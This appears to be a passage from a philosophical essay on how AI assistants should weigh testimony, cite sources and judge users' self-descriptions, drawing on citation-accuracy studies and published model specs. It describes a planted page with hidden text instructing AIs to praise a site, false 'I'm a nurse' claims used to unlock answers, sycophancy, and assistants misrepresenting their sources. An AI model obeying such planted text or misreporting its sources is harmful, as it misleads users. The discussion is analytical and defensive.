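Developers can test the fourth requirement by changing only the speaker's identity. The press release for Germani and Spitale's study, on the German science news service idw, similarly advises users to ask a question with and without the source, and says that a changed answer probably means bias. This is good advice for judging an argument but too simple for testimony, because an answer ought to change when the user learns that a claim came from the county clerk.

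Fairness and accuracy mostly align here, since both require the AI to examine individual sources more closely. They conflict when closer examination doesn't help. Believing all 290 claims from unfamiliar sites that the AI can't assess would treat honest small papers the same as institutions. But it would also add 102 false beliefs along with 188 true ones, which isn't worthwhile if false beliefs do enough harm. Any concession to papers without a record also helps impostors, who can claim to be new and short of staff.

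Accuracy and fairness can also conflict when a statistic is true. Suppose a developer found that users writing in a second language gave slightly less accurate accounts of public meetings. An AI that used this statistic would be a little more accurate on average, but it would give careful witnesses less credit for a reason unrelated to their care. Using the statistic is consistent with matching credit to the evidence, so the objection to it has to be moral. Ignoring it would usually reduce accuracy very little, because the AI can learn far more by asking a witness where she sat and what she heard than by judging her grammar.

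## What an AI owes its user when it passes a claim on

An AI that has weighed its sources fairly still has to decide what to tell the user. In the county example, it could answer "Yes, the candidate voted against the bond", or describe the article and leave the question open. The right choice depends partly on what kind of speaker an AI is, and philosophers disagree about whether its answers count as testimony.

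### Vouching for a claim

The Assurance View, on which speakers take responsibility for what they tell people, needs an account of what telling involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Edward Hinchman's definition of telling, in which the speaker intends

- that the hearer gain a reason to believe the claim;
- that the hearer recognise this intention; and
- that the hearer gain the reason by recognising it.

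The hearer must also recognise all of this. The definition seems too demanding even for people, because young children learn from what their parents tell them long before they can think about such layered intentions. It also excludes any AI that has no intentions.

Someone who reads an AI's answer over the user's shoulder is like Evelyn, the eavesdropper in Lackey's objection to the assurance view, who seemed to need no assurance. Both readers have good reason to believe the answer if it rests on the minutes of the county meeting, and neither does if it rests on a fake newspaper. An AI's answer can therefore justify belief even if the AI can't give assurances, but the user has no one to hold responsible when the answer is wrong.

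### Whether an AI can testify

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the common view that machines can't testify: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust and not merely rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony". But she accepts that a passenger who learns that a machine produced the announcement still has reason to believe it.

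*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) explains why the distinction might matter. People who lie risk their reputations, and a doctor who misses a common disease faces blame. These social pressures are part of what makes it reasonable to believe people, and an AI doesn't feel them. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that an AI's statements aren't testimony, even if audiences treat them as such. *Can Machines Testify?* (Cummins, 2026) replies to views of this kind that the conditions limiting testimony to humans reflect intuition rather than anything testimony requires.

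Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for claims that an AI generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that users experience much as they would a person's statement. The people and organisations behind the system are responsible for these claims. Freiman leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them, which is hard when a developer, a search company and a website's owner have all contributed to an answer.

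Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories such as AI-testimony help much. Suppose a student asks several language models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits the best one. The professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony because the student selected it, but it raises the same questions. Even with a definition, people would still have to work out when to believe an AI.

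Bell suggests treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. The idea comes from Mary Hesse's work on scientific analogies. The analogy works when the similarities between the AI and a person are relevant to the question and no known difference interferes. For example, someone choosing between two human experts would compare their track records and look for signs of bias. The same kinds of evidence help in choosing between two AIs, even though neither has beliefs.

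Bell's method gives a mixed result when applied to duties. A good witness explains how she knows something, admits her doubts and doesn't present a rumour as something she saw. These habits help the listener whatever is going on in the speaker's mind, so an AI should have them too. But Bell also lists differences between AIs and people: an AI can't be sincere, it suffers no consequences from its answers, and it makes no sense to resent it. Because of these differences, the company that runs the AI has to answer for its mistakes.

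In *Credible LLMs*, a talk on unfinished research, Löschke (2025) argues that developers should make AI advisers credible as well as trustworthy. A trustworthy adviser cares about the person asking and considers that person's whole life, while a credible one knows the subject and aims at the truth about it. During the pandemic, a virologist could credibly predict how infections would rise without a lockdown, but the prediction alone didn't settle whether to have one. Löschke suggests that a credible AI would present information without nudging the user, be willing to say unwelcome things, and make clear where its expertise ends.

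By this standard, the AI should tell the voter what it has found about the bond, but not whether that is a reason to support the other candidate. Löschke admits that a language model can't aim at the truth, so its design has to make it behave as if it did.

### The creationist teacher

Many philosophers have held the Transmission View, on which a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. They compare testimony with memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew. If the view is right and AIs know nothing, users can't gain knowledge by taking an AI's word.

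Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist who teaches fourth-grade biology. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it, but her pupils believe her and seem to gain knowledge anyway. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) points out, in discussing AI, that Lackey requires the testimony to be reliable but doesn't require the speaker to know that it is true.

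An AI that accurately summarises the county minutes is quite like Stella. It may believe nothing, but the clerk who wrote the minutes knew how the candidate voted, and the summary passes that on. The comparison is weaker if the AI relies on the unknown website. Stella's textbook came from people who knew the subject, but the website's article may come from someone who never found out how the candidate voted. The comparison fails if the AI adds something its source doesn't contain. Stella's pupils couldn't learn biology from her if she made up a third of her lessons and they couldn't tell which third. So what users can learn from an AI depends on how well it chooses sources and how closely it follows them.

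Another of Lackey's cases suggests a duty to pass on doubts. An eye doctor warns Persia that her eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. The doctor is usually right but is wrong this time. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. Lackey argues that Fred, who hasn't heard about the drops, can know that there was a badger even though Persia can't.

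Even if Lackey is right, Fred was lucky. If the drops had worked as the doctor expected, Fred would have been just as confident and might well have been wrong. Persia should have mentioned the warning. An AI that finds a reason to doubt the county site but leaves it out of its answer puts its user in Fred's position.

### Asserting and reporting

"The candidate voted against the bond" is an assertion, so it is false if the minutes later show that the candidate voted for the bond. "The County Courier reports that the candidate voted against the bond" is a report, and it would still be accurate because it claims only that the Courier published this. (The County Courier is an invented name for the unknown site.)

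An AI should assert the claim when its credence is high enough for the stakes, and otherwise report it. The right wording depends on the evidence:

| What the AI has found | Does it assert how the candidate voted? | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The minutes record a vote against | Yes | "Yes. The minutes of the county meeting record a vote against the bond." |
| Two newspapers with reporters at the meeting agree | Yes, with a qualification | "Very probably. Two newspapers that sent reporters say so, but I couldn't find the minutes." |
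| The article and its four copies | No | "I couldn't confirm this. One site, the County Courier, reports a vote against the bond, and four others carry the same text. I found no official record and couldn't establish who runs the site." |
| The article and the minutes disagree | Yes | "No. The minutes record a vote for the bond, although the County Courier reported the opposite." |

An AI can mislead a user even when it accurately reports what a source says. If a user asks how the candidate voted and the AI replies only that the Courier reports a vote against the bond, the user will reasonably assume the AI believes the article, since otherwise there would be little point in mentioning it. "Several local outlets report" would be worse, because it suggests several newsrooms when the outlets may not have even one between them. So when an AI reports a claim, it should also give its own assessment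 of it.

An AI can also attribute too much to a source. It can check the article's calculation of the bond's cost, so it should assert that the multiplication is right and attribute to the article only the number of households and the cost per household.

### What the answer should include

The user needs to know who runs a source as well as its name. "The County Courier" sounds like a newspaper, so a user who sees only the name may trust the article more than they should. Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, complains that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences", according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Broadcasters have an interest in keeping their names visible, but Jiménez is right that readers use such signs to tell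 a real newsroom from an imitation.

Some cited pages may have no human author. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detection program, which classified about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and machine-written text can be accurate, but the AI should still tell the user when a page has no named author.

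The AI should also present the five matching articles as one source, since a user who sees five links will probably assume they are independent. Even independent sources can agree less than they appear to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives each conclude that exactly one person stole the curry, but one has evidence that it was Steph and the other that it was Seth. Someone who hears only that there was one thief will think the detectives support each other. Similarly, if one paper names the candidate as the only member to oppose the bond and another names a colleague, an AI shouldn't summarise them as agreeing that one member opposed it.

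The AI's wording also has to match its credence. If 30% of pages like the Courier's are planted, the article raises the AI's credence only to 0.39, so "the candidate probably voted against the bond" would be wrong. "I'm not certain" is accurate, but "I found no official record" is more helpful because it explains the uncertainty and shows the user what would settle the question.

The AI should cite the pages it used. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating an AI's displayed citations as a complete record of what it retrieved, because the pages a system visits can differ from those it cites. If the answer came from the model's training, the AI should say so instead of linking to a page on the same subject.

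### How accurate the citations are

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. The researchers took extracts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, 1,600 queries in all (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

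The tools were generally bad at declining when they couldn't answer accurately. They invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals, and even a licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee correct citations. The products have changed a lot since then, so the test is now mainly useful as history. It also measured whether a tool could identify an article, not whether the article supported what the tool said about it.

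For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. Of the 2,709 answers to the main set of questions, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as claims that the cited source didn't support or no sources at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

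In one answer, Gemini cited a Radio France programme about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. The segment was satire, and the link led to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph that contained none of the information. Gemini also mentioned a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. The page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a Le Monde article that only subscribers could read, so a user trying to trace the claim would have had to stop there.

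The journalists were judging how AI assistants treated their own employers' work. They had asked the assistants to use that work where possible, which may have made the test harder than ordinary use. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026 and doesn't appear to have repeated the study, but other researchers have since published larger tests.

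*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from online expert forums to ten models and assessed 761,495 citations. Of these, 30.6% misrepresented their sources, and 27.1% led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. The figures for a Claude Haiku model were 30.1% and 12.3%.

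An AI model made these judgements, though it agreed closely with human annotators on samples. The researchers also rated suitability by type of publication, so a blog by a leading surgeon would count as unsuitable for a medical question. The 27.1% therefore measures how often models chose weak types of source, not how often they chose bad individual sources. The 30.6% is more worrying for the comparison with Stella, because it measures whether the models passed on what their sources contained.

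The most recent evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes overviews collected in September 2026 for more than 3,400 health questions. It estimates that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements the researchers could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

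Citations were also missing more often where users most needed them. On questions the researchers classified as high-risk, 17.6% of the overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. The 56.7% figure is an estimate because a program judged whether statements were supported. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and the researchers corrected for its errors.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors and found that their accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported them. Perhaps the model often produced the right answer from its training and attached links that didn't contain it. Whatever the reason, users can't treat a well-cited overview as more likely to be correct. Good citations would still let them find out where a claim came from, which they can't do from a link to a page that doesn't make the claim.

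Bad citations also harm the source, because readers may trust it less for a mistake the AI made. The EBU report quotes BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### Who should do the judging

One objection to attributing claims is that it leaves the user to judge the sources. Someone who asks an AI how a candidate voted doesn't want to assess five websites, and most users won't follow the links anyway. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. A company could also use constant attribution to avoid responsibility, by claiming that its AI only reported what others had said.

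Iizuka offers a simple model that helps show when attribution is worth the trouble. Suppose an AI's claims are true with probability a, and the user correctly accepts true claims and ignores false ones with probability b. The share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is

ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If 60% of the AI's claims are true and the user judges them correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the user believes will be true. If the user can only guess, the figure stays at 60%. Attribution helps only if it improves the user's judgement, and the name of an unfamiliar site may not. If it raised the user's accuracy from 50% to 60%, the share of believed claims that are true would rise only to 69%.

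The objection is therefore a good one against answers that just list sources, but much weaker against an AI that gives its conclusion first and explains the weak points. A user can understand "I couldn't confirm this, because the only source is a site with no named owner" in a few seconds, without knowing anything about the site.

Citing every claim the same way also hides the ones that need care. Suppose seventeen of an answer's twenty claims come from official records and three come from the Courier. If all twenty carry the same small link, nothing draws the user's attention to those three. The AI can cite the seventeen with links alone and name the Courier in the text for the other three. It should name sources in the text for more claims when a mistake could do serious harm.

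Users also need some attribution because they often have evidence of their own. Löschke thinks people should treat an AI's advice as a weighty reason alongside their other reasons, not as a replacement for them. That is hard to do if they don't know what the advice is based on.

Suppose a voter has read the article in the Courier, which the voter takes for an ordinary local paper, and has a credence of 0.69 that the candidate voted against the bond. The voter then asks an AI, which has found only the same article and answers "Yes". If the voter treats this answer as a second, independent and equally good report, the credence will rise to 0.95, although there is no new evidence. If the AI had named the Courier, the voter would have recognised the article and stayed at 0.69.

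## Proposed rules for how an AI should weigh sources

An AI can tell a user exactly where a claim came from and still trust the source too much or too little. Its developer therefore needs a rule for how much the AI should believe a source in the first place. Loi has proposed principles for this, and Marchal and colleagues have proposed a broader framework for trustworthy AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the rules they want their own models to follow.

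### Ignoring sources or attending to them openly

Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution" of ethical principles, and Loi wants a similar document for how an AI forms and expresses beliefs, so that people outside the company could read the rules and dispute them. At present, models seem to have no settled policy on sources. In one of Loi's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 concluded that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on who makes it, but in another it stressed the importance of considering the source.

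The approach Loi calls Platonic assumes that there is a correct way to reason and that designers can specify it. The AI judges arguments by their logic and evidence and ignores who makes them. A central authority approves models, sources and viewpoints, and auditors check whether the AI's answers match. The name comes from Karl Popper's criticism of political philosophies that claim privileged access to the truth.

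Loi prefers a Liberal approach, which gives nobody that privilege. ("Liberal" here refers to constitutions that protect disagreement, not to a political party or wing.) The approach draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that humans evolved reasoning mainly to persuade one another and judge one another's arguments, which would explain why people reason best when others challenge them. It lets an AI consider who is speaking, as long as the AI does so openly and applies the same standards to every side.

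A Platonist sees confirmation bias as a fault to eliminate. On the Liberal view, it can be useful when two sides argue, because each puts its own case strongly and attacks the weak points in the other's. It does harm when nobody pushes back. Loi describes sycophancy, an AI's tendency to go along with its user, as the same bias with no opponent to correct it.

Loi agrees with the Platonist about claims that an AI can check for itself, so the dispute is about testimony.

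### Policies that nobody could reasonably reject

A Liberal constitution needs a way to test rules without assuming that whoever writes it already knows the right ones. Loi adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asked whether anyone subject to a principle could reasonably reject it. For an AI's policy on beliefs, the people entitled to object are those who want inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting. Each person's complaint counts separately, so a benefit to many users doesn't automatically outweigh a heavy burden on a few.

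A developer could have an AI trust sources by default or require positive reasons to trust each one. A new local paper with two reporters could object to the stricter policy because the AI would believe nothing the paper printed. A voter could object to default trust because the AI would repeat stories invented by fake newspapers. The owner of a fake newspaper has no standing to object to either policy, because he doesn't want inquiry to correct itself.

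The paper's and the voter's complaints both count under the test, but it provides no way to weigh one against the other, so it can't be used to choose between these two policies. It is more useful for ruling out policies that almost everyone could reject, such as hiding sources. It also supports examining individual sites before applying a default for their class, since doing so weakens both complaints.

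### The eight principles

Loi derives eight principles from the test, and explains who could reject a policy that ignored each of them.

| Principle | What the AI should do | Who could reject the opposite policy |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show its reasons, its evidence and its judgements about sources, without presenting them as a verified record of its internal workings | Anyone who might need to correct the reasoning |
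| Costly signal crediting | Give extra weight to a statement that costs its source something, if the cost is real and bears on reliability | Speakers whose costly testimony the AI would dismiss |
| Challenge-responsiveness | Answer objections with reasons, instead of dropping the view or merely repeating it | Anyone whose objection the AI would brush aside |
| Revisability | Change its policies for good reasons but not under social pressure | Anyone who has grounds for a change |
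| Calibration | Avoid both overstating its confidence and hedging too much | People misled by overconfidence, and people who need usable advice |
| Provenance | Distinguish what came from training, inference, the conversation and outside retrieval | Anyone trying to trace an error |
| Representation fairness | Describe disagreements without distorting or omitting positions | Anyone whose position it would distort |
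| Gaming resistance | Reach the same judgement when someone rewords the same question or evidence | Users who lack the skill to word things advantageously |

Only the principle about costly signals bears directly on how much to believe a source. The others mostly govern how an AI explains, defends and corrects its judgement. An AI could follow all eight principles and still not know how much to believe an article on an unfamiliar local site, although it would have to admit that it didn't know.

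### What to ask about a source

Loi adds four "orientations", habits of attention that help an AI apply the principles. Suppose the engineer who designed a county's flood wall says it is about to fail.

1. Expected position. The AI works out what the source would normally say. An engineer would normally defend her own design.
2. Costs of deviation. It asks what the source loses by saying something else. The losses may be material, social or psychological, and the engineer could lose her job, her colleagues' respect and her confidence in her own work.
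3. Epistemic context. It separates what it can check from what it must take on trust. It may be able to check the engineer's calculations but not her measurements.
4. Epistemic standing. It considers what the source is in a position to know. The engineer knows about the wall but perhaps not about the county's budget. The AI also has to consider its own position, including whether it should defer to her.

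The AI must base the position it expects from a source on the source's record and public commitments, not on stereotypes. Loi adds this safeguard because a prejudiced idea of what a group believes would lead the AI to misjudge its members repeatedly. The label "a person from China" reveals no public commitments, so under this rule an AI can't use it to predict the person's view on Taiwan.

These questions resemble the ones a hearer asks in Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism, but they work well only for sources with a known position. If nobody can find out who runs a site, the AI can't tell what the owner would be expected to publish or what the owner would lose by publishing something else.

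### Keeping three judgements apart

Loi wants an AI to answer three questions separately: whether the named source actually made the argument, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the argument is good. In some of the ratings Loi examined, the models seemed to mix these questions, rating an argument lower because they judged it unlikely to come from the named politician or group.

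Suppose the County Courier, the unknown site from the earlier example, quotes the engineer as saying that the water is 40 centimetres below the top of the wall and rising 5 centimetres a day, so it will spill over in eight days. If there is a 30% chance that the site invented the quotation, the AI should doubt the measurements, but it has no reason to doubt that 40 divided by 5 is 8. The argument also assumes that the water will keep rising at the same rate, which is a weakness whoever made the argument.

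The judgements still affect one another. Suppose the measurements are 95% likely to be right if the engineer gave them, and 50% likely if the site made up the quotation. The AI's credence in them should then be

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

An AI that reported only one score for the article would hide the reason for its doubt. If it gave the judgements separately, a user who had heard the engineer say this on the radio could remove the doubt about the quotation and raise the credence to 0.95. I think separate reporting is the most useful of Loi's proposals, because a developer can adopt it without accepting anything else in the theory.

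### A Platonist who writes rules about sources

Loi's simpler argument against the Platonic approach is that ignoring sources discards evidence. This argument succeeds against a Platonist who ignores every source, but Loi accepts that a more sophisticated Platonist could write rules for when expertise matters or when a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves credit.

Loi argues against this opponent that nobody can write adequate rules in advance. The consequences for a conservative who defends a progressive policy may be more or less severe than for a progressive who defends a conservative one, and they also depend on the institution. A rule that gave both speakers the same extra weight would be inaccurate, and a list of all the differences would never be finished.

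That is a good objection to a table of fixed bonuses, but not to every general rule. Bayes' rule applies to every institution, because the differences between institutions affect the likelihood ratio. Loi could reply that estimating the ratio takes judgement that no rule can supply. But an AI following Loi's principles would have to make the same estimate, so the difficulty isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

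The eight principles are themselves general rules written in advance. Calibration needs a standard of correctness, because nobody can measure it without knowing which claims are true. Loi allows a Liberal constitution to make substantive claims like this as long as they remain open to revision.

Loi's Platonic approach also requires the AI to ignore who is speaking, yet it treats claims as credible because approved sources and institutions make them. These two ideas conflict, since an authority that keeps a list of approved newspapers is judging claims by who makes them.

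The remaining disagreement is about who may challenge the rules. A developer could publish a rule that gives unfamiliar local sites a likelihood ratio of 2.5, invite publishers to dispute the figure, and revise it when they produce better evidence. This process would provide most of the openness that Loi wants. The rule would also be easier to audit than Loi's eight principles, because Loi allows two systems that follow the principles to reach different conclusions and leaves the writing of auditable standards to later work.

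Fixed rules also suit systems that are easy to sway. Revisability requires an AI to tell a good reason from pressure, and Loi's studies did not test whether models can do this. Some of the small models described earlier changed their answers to agree with a dog. Until a developer can show that its model does better, the developer has good reason to use a published ratio that nobody can talk the model out of.

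### Google's framework

Marchal and colleagues write about what they call epistemic AI agents, systems that pursue goals such as gaining knowledge or avoiding error without sustained human input, and that change the information environment around them. An AI that chooses its own searches about a county vote and informs thousands of voters is already close to being one. The researchers expect later systems to work as journalists who gather news in real time, or as archivists who influence which knowledge future generations can find.

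Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI should share human goals concerning knowledge, and that people should be able to verify its competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. They fear that people will lose skills by relying on AI and that what AI systems treat as knowledge will drift away from human standards. They therefore want technical systems for recording provenance, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience.

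For the county question, competence would mean that the AI had answered many similar questions correctly, judged against the minutes. The answer "the minutes record a vote against the bond" is falsifiable because a reader could disprove it if it were false, whereas "some have questioned the candidate's commitment to flood safety" is too vague to disprove. A virtuous AI would admit that it hadn't found the minutes. A provenance record would show that four sites copied the Courier, so all five count as one source.

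Each property makes up for a limitation in the others. A competence test gives an average score, which doesn't show which answers are wrong. Provenance records help to find the wrong answers, but a fake article can also have a complete record of its origin.

Marchal and colleagues side with the view that an AI's outputs can be justified if the AI reliably tracks the truth, even without understanding it. This resembles Burge's idea of entitlement. But they also want people to be able to verify that the AI deserves trust, which is closer to reductionism. The two positions are compatible if the developer has the evidence that the AI lacks.

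The framework applies most directly to whether users should trust the AI, while Loi's principles address how the AI should decide which sources to trust. A competence test could show that an AI believes too many fake newspapers, but the developer would still need a rule about sources to fix the problem.

### One certifier or many intermediaries

A developer could give the AI a central list of approved sources instead of letting it judge sources itself, as in Loi's description of Platonic governance. Alternatively, the AI could combine the published judgements of many human intermediaries, such as editors, librarians and fact-checkers.

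Having many intermediaries classify sites helps only if they do their own work. Suppose a central body classifies 95% of sites correctly, while five smaller groups each classify 85% correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority of the five will be right about 97% of the time, slightly more often than the central body. But if two of the groups copy a third, those three always form the majority, and its accuracy falls to 85%.

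Several intermediaries are also harder to corrupt than one central body. The owner of a fake newspaper would have to deceive at least three of the five groups instead of just the central body. If the central body makes a mistake, every AI that uses its list repeats it.

Central certification has practical advantages, though. A large body can pay investigators, publish one set of criteria and hear appeals from publishers. It may be hard to find even one group willing to examine the news sites of a small county, let alone five. A central body is well suited to questions that records can settle, such as who owns a site, but less suited to judging political slant, because its own views may affect the result and no other rating would correct it.

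An AI can use both systems by treating a central list as one more source and its certificates as claims about other sources.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules on 29 October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The constitution and the Model Spec are therefore evidence only of how the companies want their models to behave.

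Anthropic's guidance sets a default for each class of source: Claude may trust established tools but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Reductionists could accept the part about tools, because a tool becomes established by working well for many people, which is a positive reason to trust it. The guidance is least helpful with a site like the Courier, because an AI has to know that a site is unreliable before it can apply the rule.

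Both companies also deny authority to commands inside web pages and documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has a level of authority, which the model uses to resolve conflicts. The person in charge of a task can tell the model to follow text that would otherwise have no authority. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first Model Spec similarly told models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version, which also lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk.

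An instruction isn't a claim that could be true or false, so a rule about instructions resembles neither reductionism nor default trust. An instruction can still be evidence about the page it appears on. Suppose the Courier's page contains hidden text telling AI systems to call the Courier the county's most trusted newspaper. If 10% of planted pages contain such text and only 0.1% of genuine ones do, finding it should raise the AI's probability that the page is planted from 30% to 98%.

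*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* sums up the 2025 rules by placing untrusted data at the bottom of the ranking, "ignored by default". An AI should ignore commands in that data by default, but it should still treat the hidden text as information, because the text is the best evidence that the page was fake.

The new Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also says that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if someone describes the task as a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This resembles the high-stakes exception to default trust, because a model that wrongly believes nothing is real could do serious damage. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all the effects of an action, and it is hard to see why only side effects would deserve this caution.

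Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's approach relies on rules for action, while Anthropic's stresses character and virtue. In Loi's terms, OpenAI's approach is somewhat closer to the Platonic one and Anthropic's to the Liberal one. The match is loose, because both companies write their documents centrally and leave room for judgement. Anthropic may also give Claude more detailed guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and tool connections, so a critic would need to examine those as well as the constitution.

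Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about sources would be more useful if it involved a site that might be a real newspaper or an imitation of one.

### When users say who they are

A user who writes "I'm a nurse" is also a source, but the AI usually can't investigate them. Elizabeth Fricker's version of reductionism partly solves this problem. People are nearly always right about what they do for a living, so the AI only has to judge whether the user is sincere. A user who only wants an explanation of how the kidneys work has little reason to lie, so the AI can believe the claim and use more technical language.

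A user has a motive to make a false claim if it would unlock an answer the AI would otherwise withhold. Anthropic's example is a self-described nurse who asks about medication overdoses. Suppose one in five people who ask such a question are nurses, 60% of the nurses mention their job, and 5% of the others falsely claim to be nurses. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the AI's credence that the user is a nurse from 0.2 to 0.75.

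If people learn that the claim works, more of them will make it. If 30% of the non-nurses claimed to be nurses, the ratio would fall to 2 and the credence to 0.33. A policy of believing such claims makes them weaker evidence, as it does with unknown websites.

The AI can often help without deciding who the user is. If the drug's leaflet gives the maximum dose, the AI can give it to anyone. But suppose a more detailed answer would harm someone who isn't a nurse nine times as much as it would help a nurse. The AI should give that answer only if its credence that the user is a nurse is above 0.9, which the user's claim alone doesn't justify. If a hospital provides the AI to its nurses through a staff login, that credence may be above 0.9 before the user says anything.

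Some claims give the AI reason to be more careful, such as a user's mention of a peanut allergy. The AI can accept these readily, because believing a false one does the user very little harm and ignoring a true one could be fatal. A sensible policy would be for the AI to believe users by default when acting on a false claim would be harmless, and to require evidence otherwise, as in high-stakes cases like the overdose question.

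An AI with memory may store what a user said and rely on it months later. According to KIberblick, the new Model Spec has a section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz reports that it tells models to adapt to what they know about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. Loi's provenance principle suggests that the AI should also store "the user said she was a nurse" rather than "the user is a nurse", because the shorter note makes an unverified claim look like a fact.

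### Four cases

The table applies each proposal's general principles to four cases. The anonymous witness is someone who reports water coming through the flood wall at night, when nobody else is there. The certified site is an unfamiliar local paper approved by a commercial rating company such as NewsGuard.

| Case | Loi's principles | Google's framework | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county candidate | Report the article as unconfirmed, and say that the site's owner and position are unknown | Give an answer that readers can test, with a record showing that the five articles are one source | Obey no commands on the page, be sceptical if the site seems unreliable, and otherwise use judgement |
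| An anonymous sole witness | Pass on the report with its uncertainty, but give no extra credit for costs that the AI can't establish | Give the time and place so that others can check | Treat the report as information and judge its credibility |
| A user who says they are a nurse | Judge the user's identity separately from the request, and don't let clever wording change the result | Test the policy on many such requests, including false ones | Recognise that the model can't verify the claim |
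| A certified local site | Name the rating company and give its reasons | Record who certified the site, and test how accurate the ratings are | Take the rating as evidence that the site is reliable |

All the proposals would stop the AI from stating without qualification that the candidate voted against the bond, as long as it recognised that the site might be unreliable. They differ in what else they require. Google's framework would expose the four copies, and Loi's principles would make the AI explain its doubts about the Courier.

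The witness is harder to assess. The night worker may be risking a job by speaking, which would normally make the report more credible, but the AI can't confirm that an anonymous person has a job to lose, and a hoaxer could make the same claim without risking anything. Under Loi's calibration principle, the AI shouldn't qualify the warning so heavily that residents can't use it. Falsifiability is the most practical requirement here, because someone can go and check a claim like "water is coming through beside the north pump." The AI should also pass on a flood warning at a much lower credence than it would need for the vote.

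For the certified site, the AI needs to know how often the company certifies genuine sites and how often it certifies planted ones. Suppose again that 30% of unfamiliar local sites are planted, and that the company certifies 80% of the genuine ones and 5% of the planted ones. A certificate then reduces the chance that the site is planted from 30% to just under 3%. An article on the certified site raises the AI's credence in the vote from 0.2 to 0.65, whereas without the certificate it would raise it to 0.39. Even a perfect certificate would raise it only to 0.69, because genuine newspapers also make mistakes.

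Another site's lack of a certificate may be only weak evidence that the site is planted. If the company has examined so few local papers that it has certified just 20% of the genuine ones, a missing certificate raises the chance that a site is planted from 30% to only 34%. An AI that treated every uncertified paper as having failed an inspection would penalise honest papers that nobody had inspected.

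## How a novice can decide whether to trust the AI

A voter who asks an AI how the county candidate voted has to decide whether to trust the AI, much as the AI has to decide whether to trust the County Courier. Often the voter is also a novice, who doesn't know enough about the field to assess claims directly. Goldman traces this problem back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

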